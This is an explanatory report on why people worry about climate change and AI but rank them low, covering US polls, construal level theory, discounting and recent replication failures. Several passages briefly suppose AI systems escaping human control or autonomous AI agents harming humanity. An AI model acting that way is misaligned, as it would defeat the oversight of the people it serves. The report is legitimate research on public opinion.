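# Psychological distance and public concern about climate change, AI and other catastrophic risks

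## What do "psychological distance" and "low priority" mean?

Psychological distance is how remote something seems from oneself in the here and now, whether in time, place, social identity or likelihood. Psychologists developed the idea to study how people think about anything outside their immediate experience, and public opinion researchers have since applied it to climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Many people tell pollsters they are worried about these issues but put other problems first when they have to choose. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, although AI ranks low when people compare it with other problems. One possible explanation is that people may worry about a harm but not prioritize it if it seems far in the future, confined to another country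 or like something from a film. Testing this explanation requires specifying which harms are at issue and what "low" means in a poll.

### Global catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity worldwide. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom framed existential risk this broadly, so it includes some futures in which people survive. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, mentions two of his examples, a misguided world government and a badly programmed superintelligence.

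The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as the risk of human extinction. It defines a global catastrophic risk as anything that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Bostrom would therefore call a future in which machines rule over surviving humans an existential catastrophe, but under the statute it would only be a global catastrophe.

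Neither wording contains a number, and the thresholds researchers have proposed differ widely. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets the threshold at the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. A quarter is about two billion people, 200 times the lower threshold. Kemp and colleagues concede that their cut-off is partly arbitrary. As Willis and colleagues observe, cancer kills roughly 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, so the lower threshold is presumably meant for sudden and novel events. But a definition limited to sudden events would exclude much of the harm from climate change, which builds up over decades, so Willis and colleagues count slow harms too.

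Severe climate change could count as a global catastrophe under nearly any of these definitions, and the US statute lists it. The argument is over how severe it must be and how likely that is. Willis and colleagues judge that 2°C of warming is likely and would be catastrophic for some localities and regions, but not for the world. They judge that warming above 4°C could be catastrophic more widely, but put its probability below 1%.

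The risk of extinction is more contentious. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, partly because emissions are well below the worst path that scientists had modelled. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Kemp and colleagues focus on the risk above that range, citing an 18% chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. They also consider indirect risks, such as a warmed world being unable to recover from a nuclear war. They say that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases, not that extinction is probable. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give the indirect risks.

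Experts have less evidence to work with on AI. The statute's definition of these threats doesn't name AI, but it includes "emerging technologies", which Willis and colleagues take to cover AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, describes three routes to catastrophe. AI might make war more destructive or more likely to escalate; it might advance other dangerous sciences, such as biotechnology, faster than governments can respond; or people might lose control of a system that plans better than they do. In the first two, AI amplifies other dangers, and the International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023) classes it that way. From a list of 302 hazards, the report selects ten that could escalate globally, and it sets climate change and AI apart as processes that can create or worsen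 the others.

Loss of control is the most direct route to extinction, and opinion on it is sharply divided. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad. A RAND scientist, writing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, found pandemics and nuclear war more real and tangible than AI doom. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, with little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling behind any estimate. Researchers hardly have a probability distribution for AI risk comparable to the one whose tail climate scientists debate.

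### The four dimensions of distance

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, measure distance from a fixed point, the self in the here and now. Ohio State University's *A Brief Introduction to Construal Level Theory* presents the four dimensions as questions about when an event will happen, where, to whom, and whether it will happen at all. Researchers call the last dimension hypotheticality, meaning how unreal or improbable the event seems.

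A 40-year-old office worker in Manchester might consider two harms: extreme heat from climate change and loss of control over a very capable AI system. Kemp and colleagues project that, with medium-high emissions and population growth, around two billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with about 30 million now.

| Dimension | Extreme heat around 2070 | Loss of control over advanced AI |
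|---|---|---|
| Time | More than forty years off, when she will be in her eighties | No agreed date; some researchers expect such systems within years, others doubt they will come |
| Place | Mostly hot regions far from Manchester, such as parts of South Asia | Everywhere, Manchester included |
| Social identity | Mainly strangers, many of them in poorer and less stable countries | Everyone, including her own family |
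| Likelihood | A projection from climate models, with milder versions already visible | Without precedent, and experts disagree about whether it could happen |

The heat is remote in place and identity. The loss of control would reach her own street, but it is remote mainly because it may strike her as unreal. A campaign message that "this will happen here" addresses the first problem but does little for the second. Other AI harms can be close on all four dimensions, as would be the case if her employer replaced her with software next spring.

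Psychological distance is measured from the self, so a farm labourer in South Asia would fill in the heat column quite differently. Two people in the same Manchester office might also differ, because psychological distance depends on how far off 2070 feels, and that depends only partly on the number of years until then. A feeling of distance may also be accurate, since much of the worst heat will occur far from Manchester.

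### Concern, priority and action

Concern is how worried a person says they are about one issue, rated on its own. Priority is how high the person ranks that issue against others, which political scientists usually call issue salience. Action is what the person does, such as voting on the issue, giving money, joining a protest, insulating a house or giving up flights. Support for a policy in a survey falls somewhere between priority and action, because it is a stated opinion that doesn't commit the respondent to doing anything.

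People can have any one of these without the others. Willis and colleagues, adapting earlier work on the "risk perception paradox", describe a sequence from perceiving a risk, to being willing to act, to preparing or acting. The sequence can stop at several points, because a person may have stronger motives not to act, may distrust the organisation in charge or expect it to deal with the problem, or may lack the money. They note that under some conditions such factors lead to inaction even when people see the risk as high. People can also act without being concerned. For example, a homeowner who fits solar panels to cut the electricity bill has acted on climate change without thinking about it.

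A low ranking also doesn't prove that people are mistaken. Someone who cannot pay the rent has good reason to put rent first, and Willis and colleagues say that a risk is not the only proper priority for public policy just because it is catastrophic or even existential.

### What a poll can and cannot show

Pollsters measure concern and priority with four main kinds of question, and much apparent disagreement between polls comes from comparing one kind with another.

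The simplest survey question asks people to rate how worried they are about a single issue, such as climate change, from "not at all" to "very". It measures concern without requiring a trade-off, because a respondent who is very worried about the climate can be just as worried about everything else. A longer version has people rate many issues on the same scale. The pollster can then sort the issues by average score, which looks like a ranking, but respondents haven't had to choose between the issues and can give them all the top score.

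Asking respondents to choose one issue from a list forces them to prioritise, but the result depends heavily on the list. An issue that isn't on it scores zero, and splitting "the economy" into prices, wages and jobs divides its supporters and can move other issues up the ranking. Some pollsters relax the format by allowing two or three choices. The last kind is the open question, typically "What is the most important problem facing the country?", which offers no list. Respondents have to think of an issue unaided, so the format favours whatever is already on their minds, and the polling firm has to decide whether an answer such as "extreme weather" counts as climate change. The phrase "facing the country" may also steer people away from problems they see as global.

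A hypothetical poll of 100 people on seven issues shows how much results can differ between question formats. Each respondent is worried about five of the issues, which makes 500 worries in all, but can name only one issue as the most important.

| Issue | Worried about it | Name it as most important |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 95 | 41 |
| Health care | 90 | 24 |
| Climate change | 80 | 2 |
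| Crime | 75 | 10 |
| AI | 60 | 1 |
| Immigration | 50 | 15 |
| Housing | 50 | 7 |
| Total | 500 | 100 |

One newspaper could report that 80% of the public worries about climate change and another that 2% thinks it is the most important problem. Both reports would be right, because the other 78% worry about climate change but worry about something else more.

The format itself produces part of this gap. If all seven issues had tied, about 71 people would have worried about each one, but only about 14 would have put it first. Comparing issues is more informative. Of the 50 people worried about immigration, 15 (30%) put it first, compared with 2 of the 80 (2.5%) worried about climate change. Psychological distance might explain that difference, but so might several other things, such as how strongly each group feels or which issues each party has been talking about.

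Asking for a single choice also leaves out how respondents rank everything below first place. Climate change could be the second choice of all 78 remaining worriers, or the fifth, and the table would look the same. Comparisons over time can also mislead. If a war broke out and 30 respondents switched to naming it, fewer would name the older issues, even if nobody had become less worried about them.

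### Reading an effect size

Experiments on messages usually compare a group that sees a message with a group that does not. Researchers may measure worry on different scales, such as a five-point scale or one from 0 to 100, so they convert the result into an effect size. The most common is d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

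Suppose people who read about flooding in their own town average 64 out of 100 for climate worry, people who read nothing average 60, and the standard deviation in both groups is 20. Then

d = (64 − 60) / 20 = 0.2.

If individual scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 10, the same four-point difference would give a d of 0.4. A negative d would mean that the message lowered worry.

Under the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores are bell-shaped, a d of 0.2 means that the average reader of the flood story is more worried than 58% of the people who read nothing, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. At a d of 0.5, the figure is 69%.

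The value of d doesn't indicate how certain the estimate is. With 50 people in each group, a measured d of 0.2 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the message might have had no effect or even backfired. With 1,000 people in each group, the range narrows to roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

An effect size (d) for concern also does not measure a change in priority. For example, one of the 78 respondents who worry about climate change but name another problem as the most important might score the cost of living at 90 and climate change at 70. If the flood story raises her climate score to 74, she will still name the cost of living.

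## How low do climate and AI risks rank, and how worried are people?

Real polls in the United States show a gap like the one in the hypothetical poll of 100 people. About two-thirds of Americans worry about global warming, but only 1% or 2% choose it when asked for the single most important issue. Nearly three-quarters are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and about a third count AI among the issues that matter most to their vote. Pollsters gathered most of these figures in the run-up to the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and the country was at war with Iran for much of that time. The issues might rank differently in another country or a calmer year.

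### Worry about AI

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac surveyed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could still reasonably say they are concerned about it, so the 73% must include many people who don't expect a catastrophe. News coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents may also have raised the number, but it doesn't seem to have changed people's view of AI in general. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

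When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% of people said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

In the same week, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI in their joint AP-NORC poll. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought it was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. People can think AI is developing too quickly for reasons unrelated to extinction. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and just as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

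*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults, conducted between 6 and 12 July. In the survey, 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, and 44% were very concerned about people who want work being unable to find it. More people were very concerned about each of the prices listed, including petrol (56%) and electricity (54%), and far fewer were very concerned about the stock market (18%).

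The five-point lead of "the role of AI in the economy" over unemployment is probably too large to be sampling error. It is also weak evidence against the view that distant harms worry people less, because unemployment is familiar and many of the effects AI may have on the economy are still forecasts. However, respondents could have taken the AI item to include their electricity bills or pensions, which are not distant concerns.

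### Worry about climate change

Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,068 adults between 17 and 26 April for *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a regular survey by Yale and George Mason universities. Sixty-six per cent were at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29% who were very worried. Thirty-five per cent said the issue was extremely or very important to them personally, and another 30% said it was somewhat important.

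More people worried about particular harms in their own area, with 77% worried about extreme heat, 72% about drought and 63% about flooding. These numbers don't show that focusing on local effects raises worry about climate change, since a person who doubts that the climate is changing can still worry about heatwaves.

Climate worry doesn't appear to be fading either. Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026) reports a poll in which 44% of Americans thought the news underestimated the seriousness of global warming, up from 38% a year earlier. The share who thought the news exaggerated it fell from 41% to 32%, the lowest since 2006.

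On these figures, AI worries at least as many Americans as climate change does. The comparison is loose, because the surveys were five months apart and asked about different things. Quinnipiac asked about a possible threat to human survival, while Leiserowitz and colleagues asked about global warming as a whole, most of whose harms fall far short of extinction. But there is no sign that people dismiss AI risk when a pollster raises it.

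### Where climate change ranks

Hardly any voters pick climate change when they can pick only one issue. Between 23 and 25 February, Rasmussen Reports gave 1,061 likely voters a list of eight issues and asked which would matter most to their midterm vote (*Questions*, 2026). The economy got 48%, immigration 17% and health care 11%. Climate change got 2%, ahead only of energy policy (*Midterms 2026*, 2026).

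Few Americans rank climate change even second among the issues facing the country. Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) asked people to choose the biggest and second biggest issues from a list of 15, and 2% put the environment and climate change first while 5% put it second. Over the two choices, the cost of living reached 44% and crime, which rarely leads American polls, reached 11%. If two-thirds of Americans worry about global warming, roughly nine in ten of those who worry rank it third or lower.

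The Yale and George Mason survey *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2025) used a longer list. In November 2025, it asked 990 registered voters to rate how important each of 25 issues would be to their vote for Congress, then to choose one from those they had rated highest. Global warming ranked 24th in the ratings, with 35% calling it very important, and 17th in the final choice, with 1% choosing it.

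Global warming rose seven places to 17th even though its share fell sharply, to 1%. This can happen when an issue matters a great deal to a few people and little to many others, while some of its rivals matter quite a lot to most people but are almost nobody's first choice. The rank of 17th means little, however, because 1% of the 990 respondents is about ten people. Five issues (democracy, the cost of living, the economy, corruption and health care) took 58% of the first choices, which leaves an average of about 2% for each of the other 20, so a handful of respondents could move global warming several places.

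The list also separated global warming from environmental protection, which Democrats rated higher, so some voters who care about both may have picked environmental protection. That can't explain much of the low score, since only 2% picked the two when Echelon offered them as a single option.

A change of method can also change an issue's ranking. The polling company YouGov used a similar two-step question until June 2025, then began showing respondents the whole list at once, according to YouGov's *Most important issues facing the US*. Comparisons of its figures from before and after that month need to account for the change.

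Climate change does better when people can choose several issues. Research!America, an American group that campaigns for medical research, allowed three answers to its question *In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*. Between 26% and 28% of respondents chose climate change in every year from 2022 to 2024. In 2024 the figure was 26.4%, almost level with health care at 27.6%. In 2026 it was 14.5%.

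The list of issues seems to have changed between 2024 and 2026, which may partly explain this apparent collapse. "Political conflict" went from 27.2% to 0.0%, almost certainly because Research!America stopped offering it. Dropping an option should have helped the others, yet inflation and national security also fell steeply. Eleven of the issues, including climate change, together lost about 65 percentage points out of a possible 300, perhaps to issues that were new to the list. Some of the people who stopped choosing climate change may have switched to an issue they would have chosen in 2024 if it had been offered.

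Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* (2025) used one of the more generous measures, asking 1,000 adults to select every issue they consider when voting. Of these, 43.7% selected climate and the environment, while 72.3% selected inflation and 69.8% selected health care.

Pollsters can also ask people how high a priority an issue should be without comparing it with other issues, though this is closer to a measure of concern than of priority. In a second report from the April 2026 survey, Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) found that 49% of registered voters wanted global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress.

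| What respondents did | Poll | Share for climate change | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose one of 8 issues | Rasmussen Reports, February 2026 | 2% | 7th |
| Chose one of 15 issues | Echelon Insights, December 2025 | 2% | Joint 8th |
| Chose one of their own top-rated issues, from 25 | Leiserowitz and colleagues, November 2025 | 1% | 17th |
| Chose three issues | Research!America, 2026 | 14.5% | Behind at least five others |
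| Rated 25 issues, counting "very important" | Leiserowitz and colleagues, November 2025 | 35% | 24th |
| Ticked any of 6 issues | Verasight, September 2025 | 43.7% | 5th |
| Rated it alone as a government priority | Leiserowitz and colleagues, April 2026 | 49% | None |

The share runs from 1% to 49%, so a single percentage is a poor guide to how low climate change ranks. Its rank is more consistent. In every format that compares issues, it falls behind the economy or prices and behind health care, and usually behind several others. The main exception is among liberal Democrats, where it came eighth of 25 as the most important issue, though only 3% chose it.

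Low shares are also normal when a question allows only one answer. In July, Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. All economic answers together made up 29%. The cost of living, which ranks at or near the top in most other polls, made up 15%.

Pew's list of national problems, ranked by the share of respondents who call each one "very big", shows a similar pattern. In Pew Research Center (2024), inflation ranked first at 62% and climate change was in the lower part of the list, although a majority called it at least a moderately big problem. When Pew repeated the survey with 5,103 adults in April 2026, economic issues still dominated, and more people than a year earlier called health care costs and the budget deficit very big problems (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation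 as Big Problems Facing the Nation*).

Some evidence suggests that people now give climate change lower priority but are no less concerned about it. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that the share of registered voters who said global warming would be very important to their vote fell from 43% in 2020 to 39% in both 2022 and 2024, and to 35% in November 2025. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the drop since 2024 could be chance, but the eight-point drop since 2020 is less likely to be. If concern is near a record high at the same time, a decline in worry can't explain the drop.

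### Where AI ranks

AI's rank is harder to determine because most polls in which people must choose a single issue leave it out. Rasmussen's list of eight issues, Echelon's list of 15 and Verasight's list all omitted it. The evidence that AI ranks low therefore comes from questions in which people rate issues or choose as many as they like.

AP-NORC polled 1,119 adults between 8 and 12 October. About 8 in 10 registered voters said that lowering the cost of living should be one of the highest priorities for the next Congress. About 7 in 10 said the same about ending the war with Iran, and about 4 in 10 about passing new laws to regulate AI (Sanders and Catalini, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

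AI laws ranked far from the top but not at the bottom. About half of voters gave high priority to cutting the budget deficit, and about half to finding common ground between the parties. AI laws tied with investigating the Trump administration, which was a central theme of the campaign. Both ranked ahead of ending military aid to Israel, at about 3 in 10, and supporting the president's agenda, at about 2 in 10. The shares for these eight items add up to about 380%, so the average voter rated nearly four of them that highly.

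A question about new laws may also understate how much people care about AI, because some people who fear it won't trust Congress to regulate it. But AI also trailed other concerns when the same poll asked which issues mattered most to people's votes. EconoTimes reports that 35% counted AI among the most important, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war.

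Gallup used a stricter measure, counting only the voters who called an issue "extremely important" to their vote for Congress. The economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). The economy and health care each scored 50% among registered voters, and immigration and crime were also among the leading concerns (Khatib 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*). The war scored 47%, and the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, scored 30% (EconoTimes).

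An issue's score is comparable only with the scores of other issues in the same poll. The economy scored 50% on Gallup's scale and 85% on AP-NORC's. Pew's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called it "very important". Gallup's 30% for data centres and AP-NORC's 35% for AI in general therefore don't show that voters care about the two almost equally.

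Two AP-NORC polls taken about two weeks apart show that far fewer people call AI a priority when it is listed with other issues. In late September, 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. In October, about 4 in 10 registered voters rated AI laws a high priority for Congress. The samples differ somewhat, and the September question was about a goal rather than laws, but the largest difference is that it covered only AI, while the October list included the cost of living and a war.

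Voters put ending the war in Iran well above regulating AI, a ranking that is hard to explain by distance. Iran is thousands of miles away, and the people being bombed are strangers to most Americans, so the war is geographically and socially more remote than a technology many voters use at work. But the war was already happening, and nobody doubted that it was real. It may also have affected Americans through petrol prices. Daniller and colleagues found that the share very concerned about these prices rose from 34% in January, before the war, to 56% in July. If distance does shape priorities, distance in time and likelihood may matter more than physical distance, or one close consequence may be enough to outweigh the other kinds of distance.

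Data centres, by contrast, are a part of AI that can be built near people's homes. Quinnipiac found that 72% of adults would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 21% would support one, according to EconoTimes. But Gallup's voters rated data centre construction well below the war. Most people who object to a data centre nearby probably don't have one planned in their area, so their opposition may be real but have little effect on how they vote.

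### Policy support and action

People often support action on risks they rank as low priorities. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the April climate survey, 77% of registered voters supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, 58% preferred candidates who back action on global warming, and 14% preferred candidates who oppose it. A politician could take these results as permission to act, but they are weaker evidence that voters would punish a politician who didn't.

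Fewer people act on global warming than worry about it, but more act on it than call it their most important voting issue. Among the registered voters whom Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed in November 2025, 19% said they had signed a petition about global warming in the past year, 13% that they had given money to an organisation working on it and 10% that they had contacted a government official. These figures are well below the 66% of adults who worry but many times the 1% who called it their most important voting issue, so people evidently don't need to put a problem first before they act on it. Some may have exaggerated, as people often do when asked about good deeds.

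Many more said they would act if someone they liked and respected asked them to, with 54% willing to sign a petition and 32% willing to donate. Such requests may be rare, because 69% of adults said in April 2026 that they rarely or never discussed global warming with family and friends.

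## How is distance thought to weaken concern, and has the theory held up?

Construal level theory is an influential psychological account of how distance changes people's thinking. Construal level is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks of something. Trope and Liberman (2003) propose in *Temporal Construal* that people think of distant events in terms of a few general features and of near events in terms of details. For example, someone might think of a flood in 2070 as "a climate impact" but associate a flood this Friday with sandbags and ruined carpets. On this account, climate change and AI might rank low among people's concerns partly because people think of them in general terms. However, the theory doesn't always imply that distance lowers concern, and recent large experiments have found little sign of its central effect.

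### Distance and abstraction

Trope and Liberman trace the effect to habit. People usually learn the details of an event only as it approaches, and they can put off thinking about them until then. They come to associate distance with abstraction, so they think more abstractly about a distant event even when they know just as much about it as about a near one.

Liberman and Trope tested the theory in 1998 by asking 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between a description of how someone does it and one of why. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract "why" descriptions. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues calculate the effect as d = 0.92 in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026).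 That is a large effect, but with so few participants the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.7.

Trope and Liberman later extended the theory to all four kinds of distance. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, they argue that the four are related in people's minds. Everyday phrases such as "remote possibility" and "near certainty" fit this idea. If one kind of distance makes an event seem distant in other ways, extreme heat in South Asia could seem less likely to an office worker in Manchester because it is far away. A message that made the heat seem closer in one way might then make it seem closer in others.

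Another version of the idea is less encouraging for campaigners. Maglio and colleagues reported in 2013 that once something seems distant in one way, people are less sensitive to further distance of any kind. Someone who already thinks of a harm as foreign would then hardly care whether it was due in 2030 or 2070.

Trautmann (2019), in *Distance from a distance*, could not reproduce this dulling effect. In two experiments, 239 students in the Dutch city of Tilburg guessed the fare for a 2.2-kilometre taxi ride, either in Tilburg or in Groningen, 270 kilometres away. The ride in Groningen should have felt shorter and therefore cheaper. In both experiments, the students guessed slightly higher fares for Groningen, though the differences could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, 174 students chose between a safer and a riskier investment, either for themselves or for an acquaintance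 in Groningen. It found no effect either.

### From distance to low priority

If people do think of distant harms more abstractly, the most direct consequence would be weaker emotion, because people are usually moved by concrete things. An office worker in Manchester can picture her own mother unable to sleep or cool down in a top-floor flat much more easily than she can picture a projection about two billion people in extreme heat. An issue that brings no image and little feeling to mind is also presumably less likely to occur to someone when a pollster asks for the country's most important problem.

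Distance doesn't always weaken emotion, though. Trope and Liberman had people choose between short films, some funny and some informative, to watch soon or later. When the purpose of watching was to get into a good mood, funniness mattered more for the later viewing. They warn that amusement is a mild feeling compared with hunger or pain. Still, fear of a catastrophe might persist at a distance in the same way, since death is central to a catastrophe.

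Distance may also reduce sympathy. People tend to attribute others' actions to character and overlook their circumstances. Trope and Liberman attribute this tendency to people thinking about others more abstractly than about themselves. Someone who thinks flood victims chose to live on a flood plain may feel less sympathy for them than someone who considers where they could afford to live.

Calderon and colleagues found a simpler bias toward similar people. Participants imagined a person either like or unlike themselves. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, who was 26 and shared her interests, or Paul, who was 44 and had little in common with her. Participants described the similar person's actions, such as looking after houseplants, in more flattering terms. This preference, rather than any difference in abstraction, accounted for the result. Describing someone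 kindly is very different from paying to protect them from a flood, but the finding suggests that social distance can matter even without a difference in abstraction.

Low perceived likelihood can also reduce concern without making an event seem abstract. A person who thinks a loss of 100 has a one-in-ten chance of happening can reasonably treat it as an expected loss of 10. According to construal level theory, an unlikely event also seems more abstract, so people might give it even less weight than its odds justify.

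### Discounting later losses

Discounting means giving a future gain or loss less weight than the same gain or loss today. Economists often assume a constant annual rate r, at which a loss of A in D years is equivalent to a loss of A/(1 + r)^D now. At 3%, a loss of 100 in 50 years is equivalent to a loss of about 23 now.

Experiments on people's choices suggest a different curve. Trope and Liberman cite many studies in which the value of a delayed outcome falls steeply at first and then more gently, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. A simple formula for it is A/(1 + kD), where A is the undiscounted value, D is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls. With k = 0.25 a year, the same loss is worth 100/(1 + 0.25 × 50) = 100/13.5, or about 7.

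| Years until a loss of 100 | Worth now at a constant 3% | Worth now under hyperbolic discounting, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 80 |
| 10 | 74 | 29 |
| 50 | 23 | 7 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 2 |

The hyperbolic curve gives less weight to the loss in 50 years, and its shape also leads people to break their own plans. Suppose a sea wall would prevent the loss, but would cost 15 and could not be built for ten years. Today, someone who discounts at a constant 3% values the cost at 11 and the loss at 23, so she approves the wall. A hyperbolic discounter values the cost at about 4 and the loss at about 7, and also approves it.

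Ten years later, the cost is due immediately and the loss is 40 years away. The constant discounter compares 15 with 31 and pays for the wall, but the hyperbolic discounter compares 15 with 9 and cancels it, although nothing about the wall has changed. Similarly, a voter could sincerely support a carbon tax that starts in ten years and oppose one that starts next month.

If the hyperbolic discounter could build the wall at any time, she would keep planning to build it later and then putting it off until the loss was less than 23 years away. That would be too late for measures that take decades to work, such as replacing a country's power stations. A constant discounter may also put off paying if delay does no harm, but she keeps to the date she chose.

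The two curves cross at about 115 years, after which the hyperbolic discounter gives the loss more weight than the constant discounter does. Hyperbolic discounting therefore explains procrastination better than it explains neglect of remote generations. It also explains less about AI if a catastrophe could come soon, because the hyperbolic discounter would still value a loss five years away at 44.

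A k of 0.25 is steep, and people may discount disasters much less steeply. According to Trope and Liberman, people discount small rewards faster than large ones, and gains faster than losses. Curves based on small sums of money therefore probably exaggerate how much people discount a catastrophe. Dread can also counteract discounting, because spending years expecting something terrible is itself unpleasant.

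### Why distance could strengthen support

Trope and Liberman's construal level theory holds that distance gives more weight to the essential features of an event and less to the incidental ones, which is hard to square with blaming distance for public indifference. Giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night may not appeal to someone about to do it, but from a distance the person may think of it as "helping another person" and find it more appealing. In one of their experiments, people chose between a radio with good sound and a poor clock and a radio with the opposite qualities. Sound, the essential feature, mattered more when the choice was for the distant future.

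Values and principles are abstract too, so distance could make climate policy more attractive by drawing attention to its purpose, protecting people, and away from details such as a higher heating bill. Distance might raise support for that goal even while discounting makes people less willing to pay for it today.

Distance can even make harms look worse. Liberman and colleagues asked people to say what they expected to happen on a bad day, either tomorrow or a year from now, and to rate each event. People expected the more distant day to be worse. They seem to have imagined a typical bad day, without the occasional pleasant moments that a real one contains.

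The theory alone therefore doesn't predict whether distance raises or lowers concern. Someone who cares about future generations out of fairness might be more concerned about a distant risk, while someone who cares because of a frightening image might be less concerned. The evidence on moral judgement is also mixed. In an early experiment, people judged acts more extremely when they imagined them in the distant future, but one team that repeated it found the opposite and another found no reliable difference.

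### Replications and corrections

For years the published evidence for the theory looked strong. *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan, Kochersberger and colleagues, 2015) combined 310 results from 125 studies and found a medium-sized effect, with a d of about 0.5 for distance in time. But only eight of the results concerned likelihood, and seven of those came from a single 2006 paper by Wakslak and colleagues.

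*Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) repeated two of the seven experiments in the original paper. In one, participants believed they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of having to perform a task. They watched a five-minute video of a woman performing it and pressed a key whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. Fewer presses would mean that they saw the task in broader, more abstract terms. In the original experiment, with 20 people, the low-chance group marked about 15 actions and the high-chance group about 49. In the replication, with 115 people, the low-chance group marked about 7 and the high-chance group about 6.

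The replication team had to film a new video because the original was no longer available, which leaves some doubt about the comparison. The other experiment used the original picture puzzles, with 120 people instead of 34, and also found no effect. Calderon and colleagues advised researchers to stop treating likelihood as a form of psychological distance until better evidence appeared.

Publication bias may explain much of the gap between the early results and the replications. Journals publish experiments that find an effect more readily than those that don't, so the average published effect tends to be too large. Calderon and colleagues (2026) report that Maier and colleagues corrected for this bias when they reanalysed the data Soderberg's team had collected, and estimated that distance has a near-zero effect on abstraction.

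Such corrections can be unreliable. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) reports that, across 15 topics in psychology, the effects in combined published results averaged nearly three times those in large replications. Three standard corrections did little to close the gap. New experiments are therefore a better test than a reanalysis of old ones. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate.

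The largest test of the theory is the international project that Calderon and colleagues published in 2026. Seventy-eight laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, each in an experiment on one kind of distance. The experiments on time and place copied earlier ones, and the team adapted their method for social identity and likelihood. In all four, people chose between the "how" and "why" descriptions. A positive d means distance made people choose more abstract descriptions, as the theory predicts.

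| Kind of distance | What participants imagined | Original d | New d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Activities tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Place | A new home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social identity | A similar or a dissimilar person | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance of helping a friend move | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

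Only time had an effect in the predicted direction distinguishable from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined next year chose an average of 0.32 more of the 19 abstract descriptions. An experiment would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and the median earlier experiment had 70. The negative effect for social identity came from the flattering descriptions of similar people, and it shrank to almost exactly zero once the team adjusted for those descriptions.

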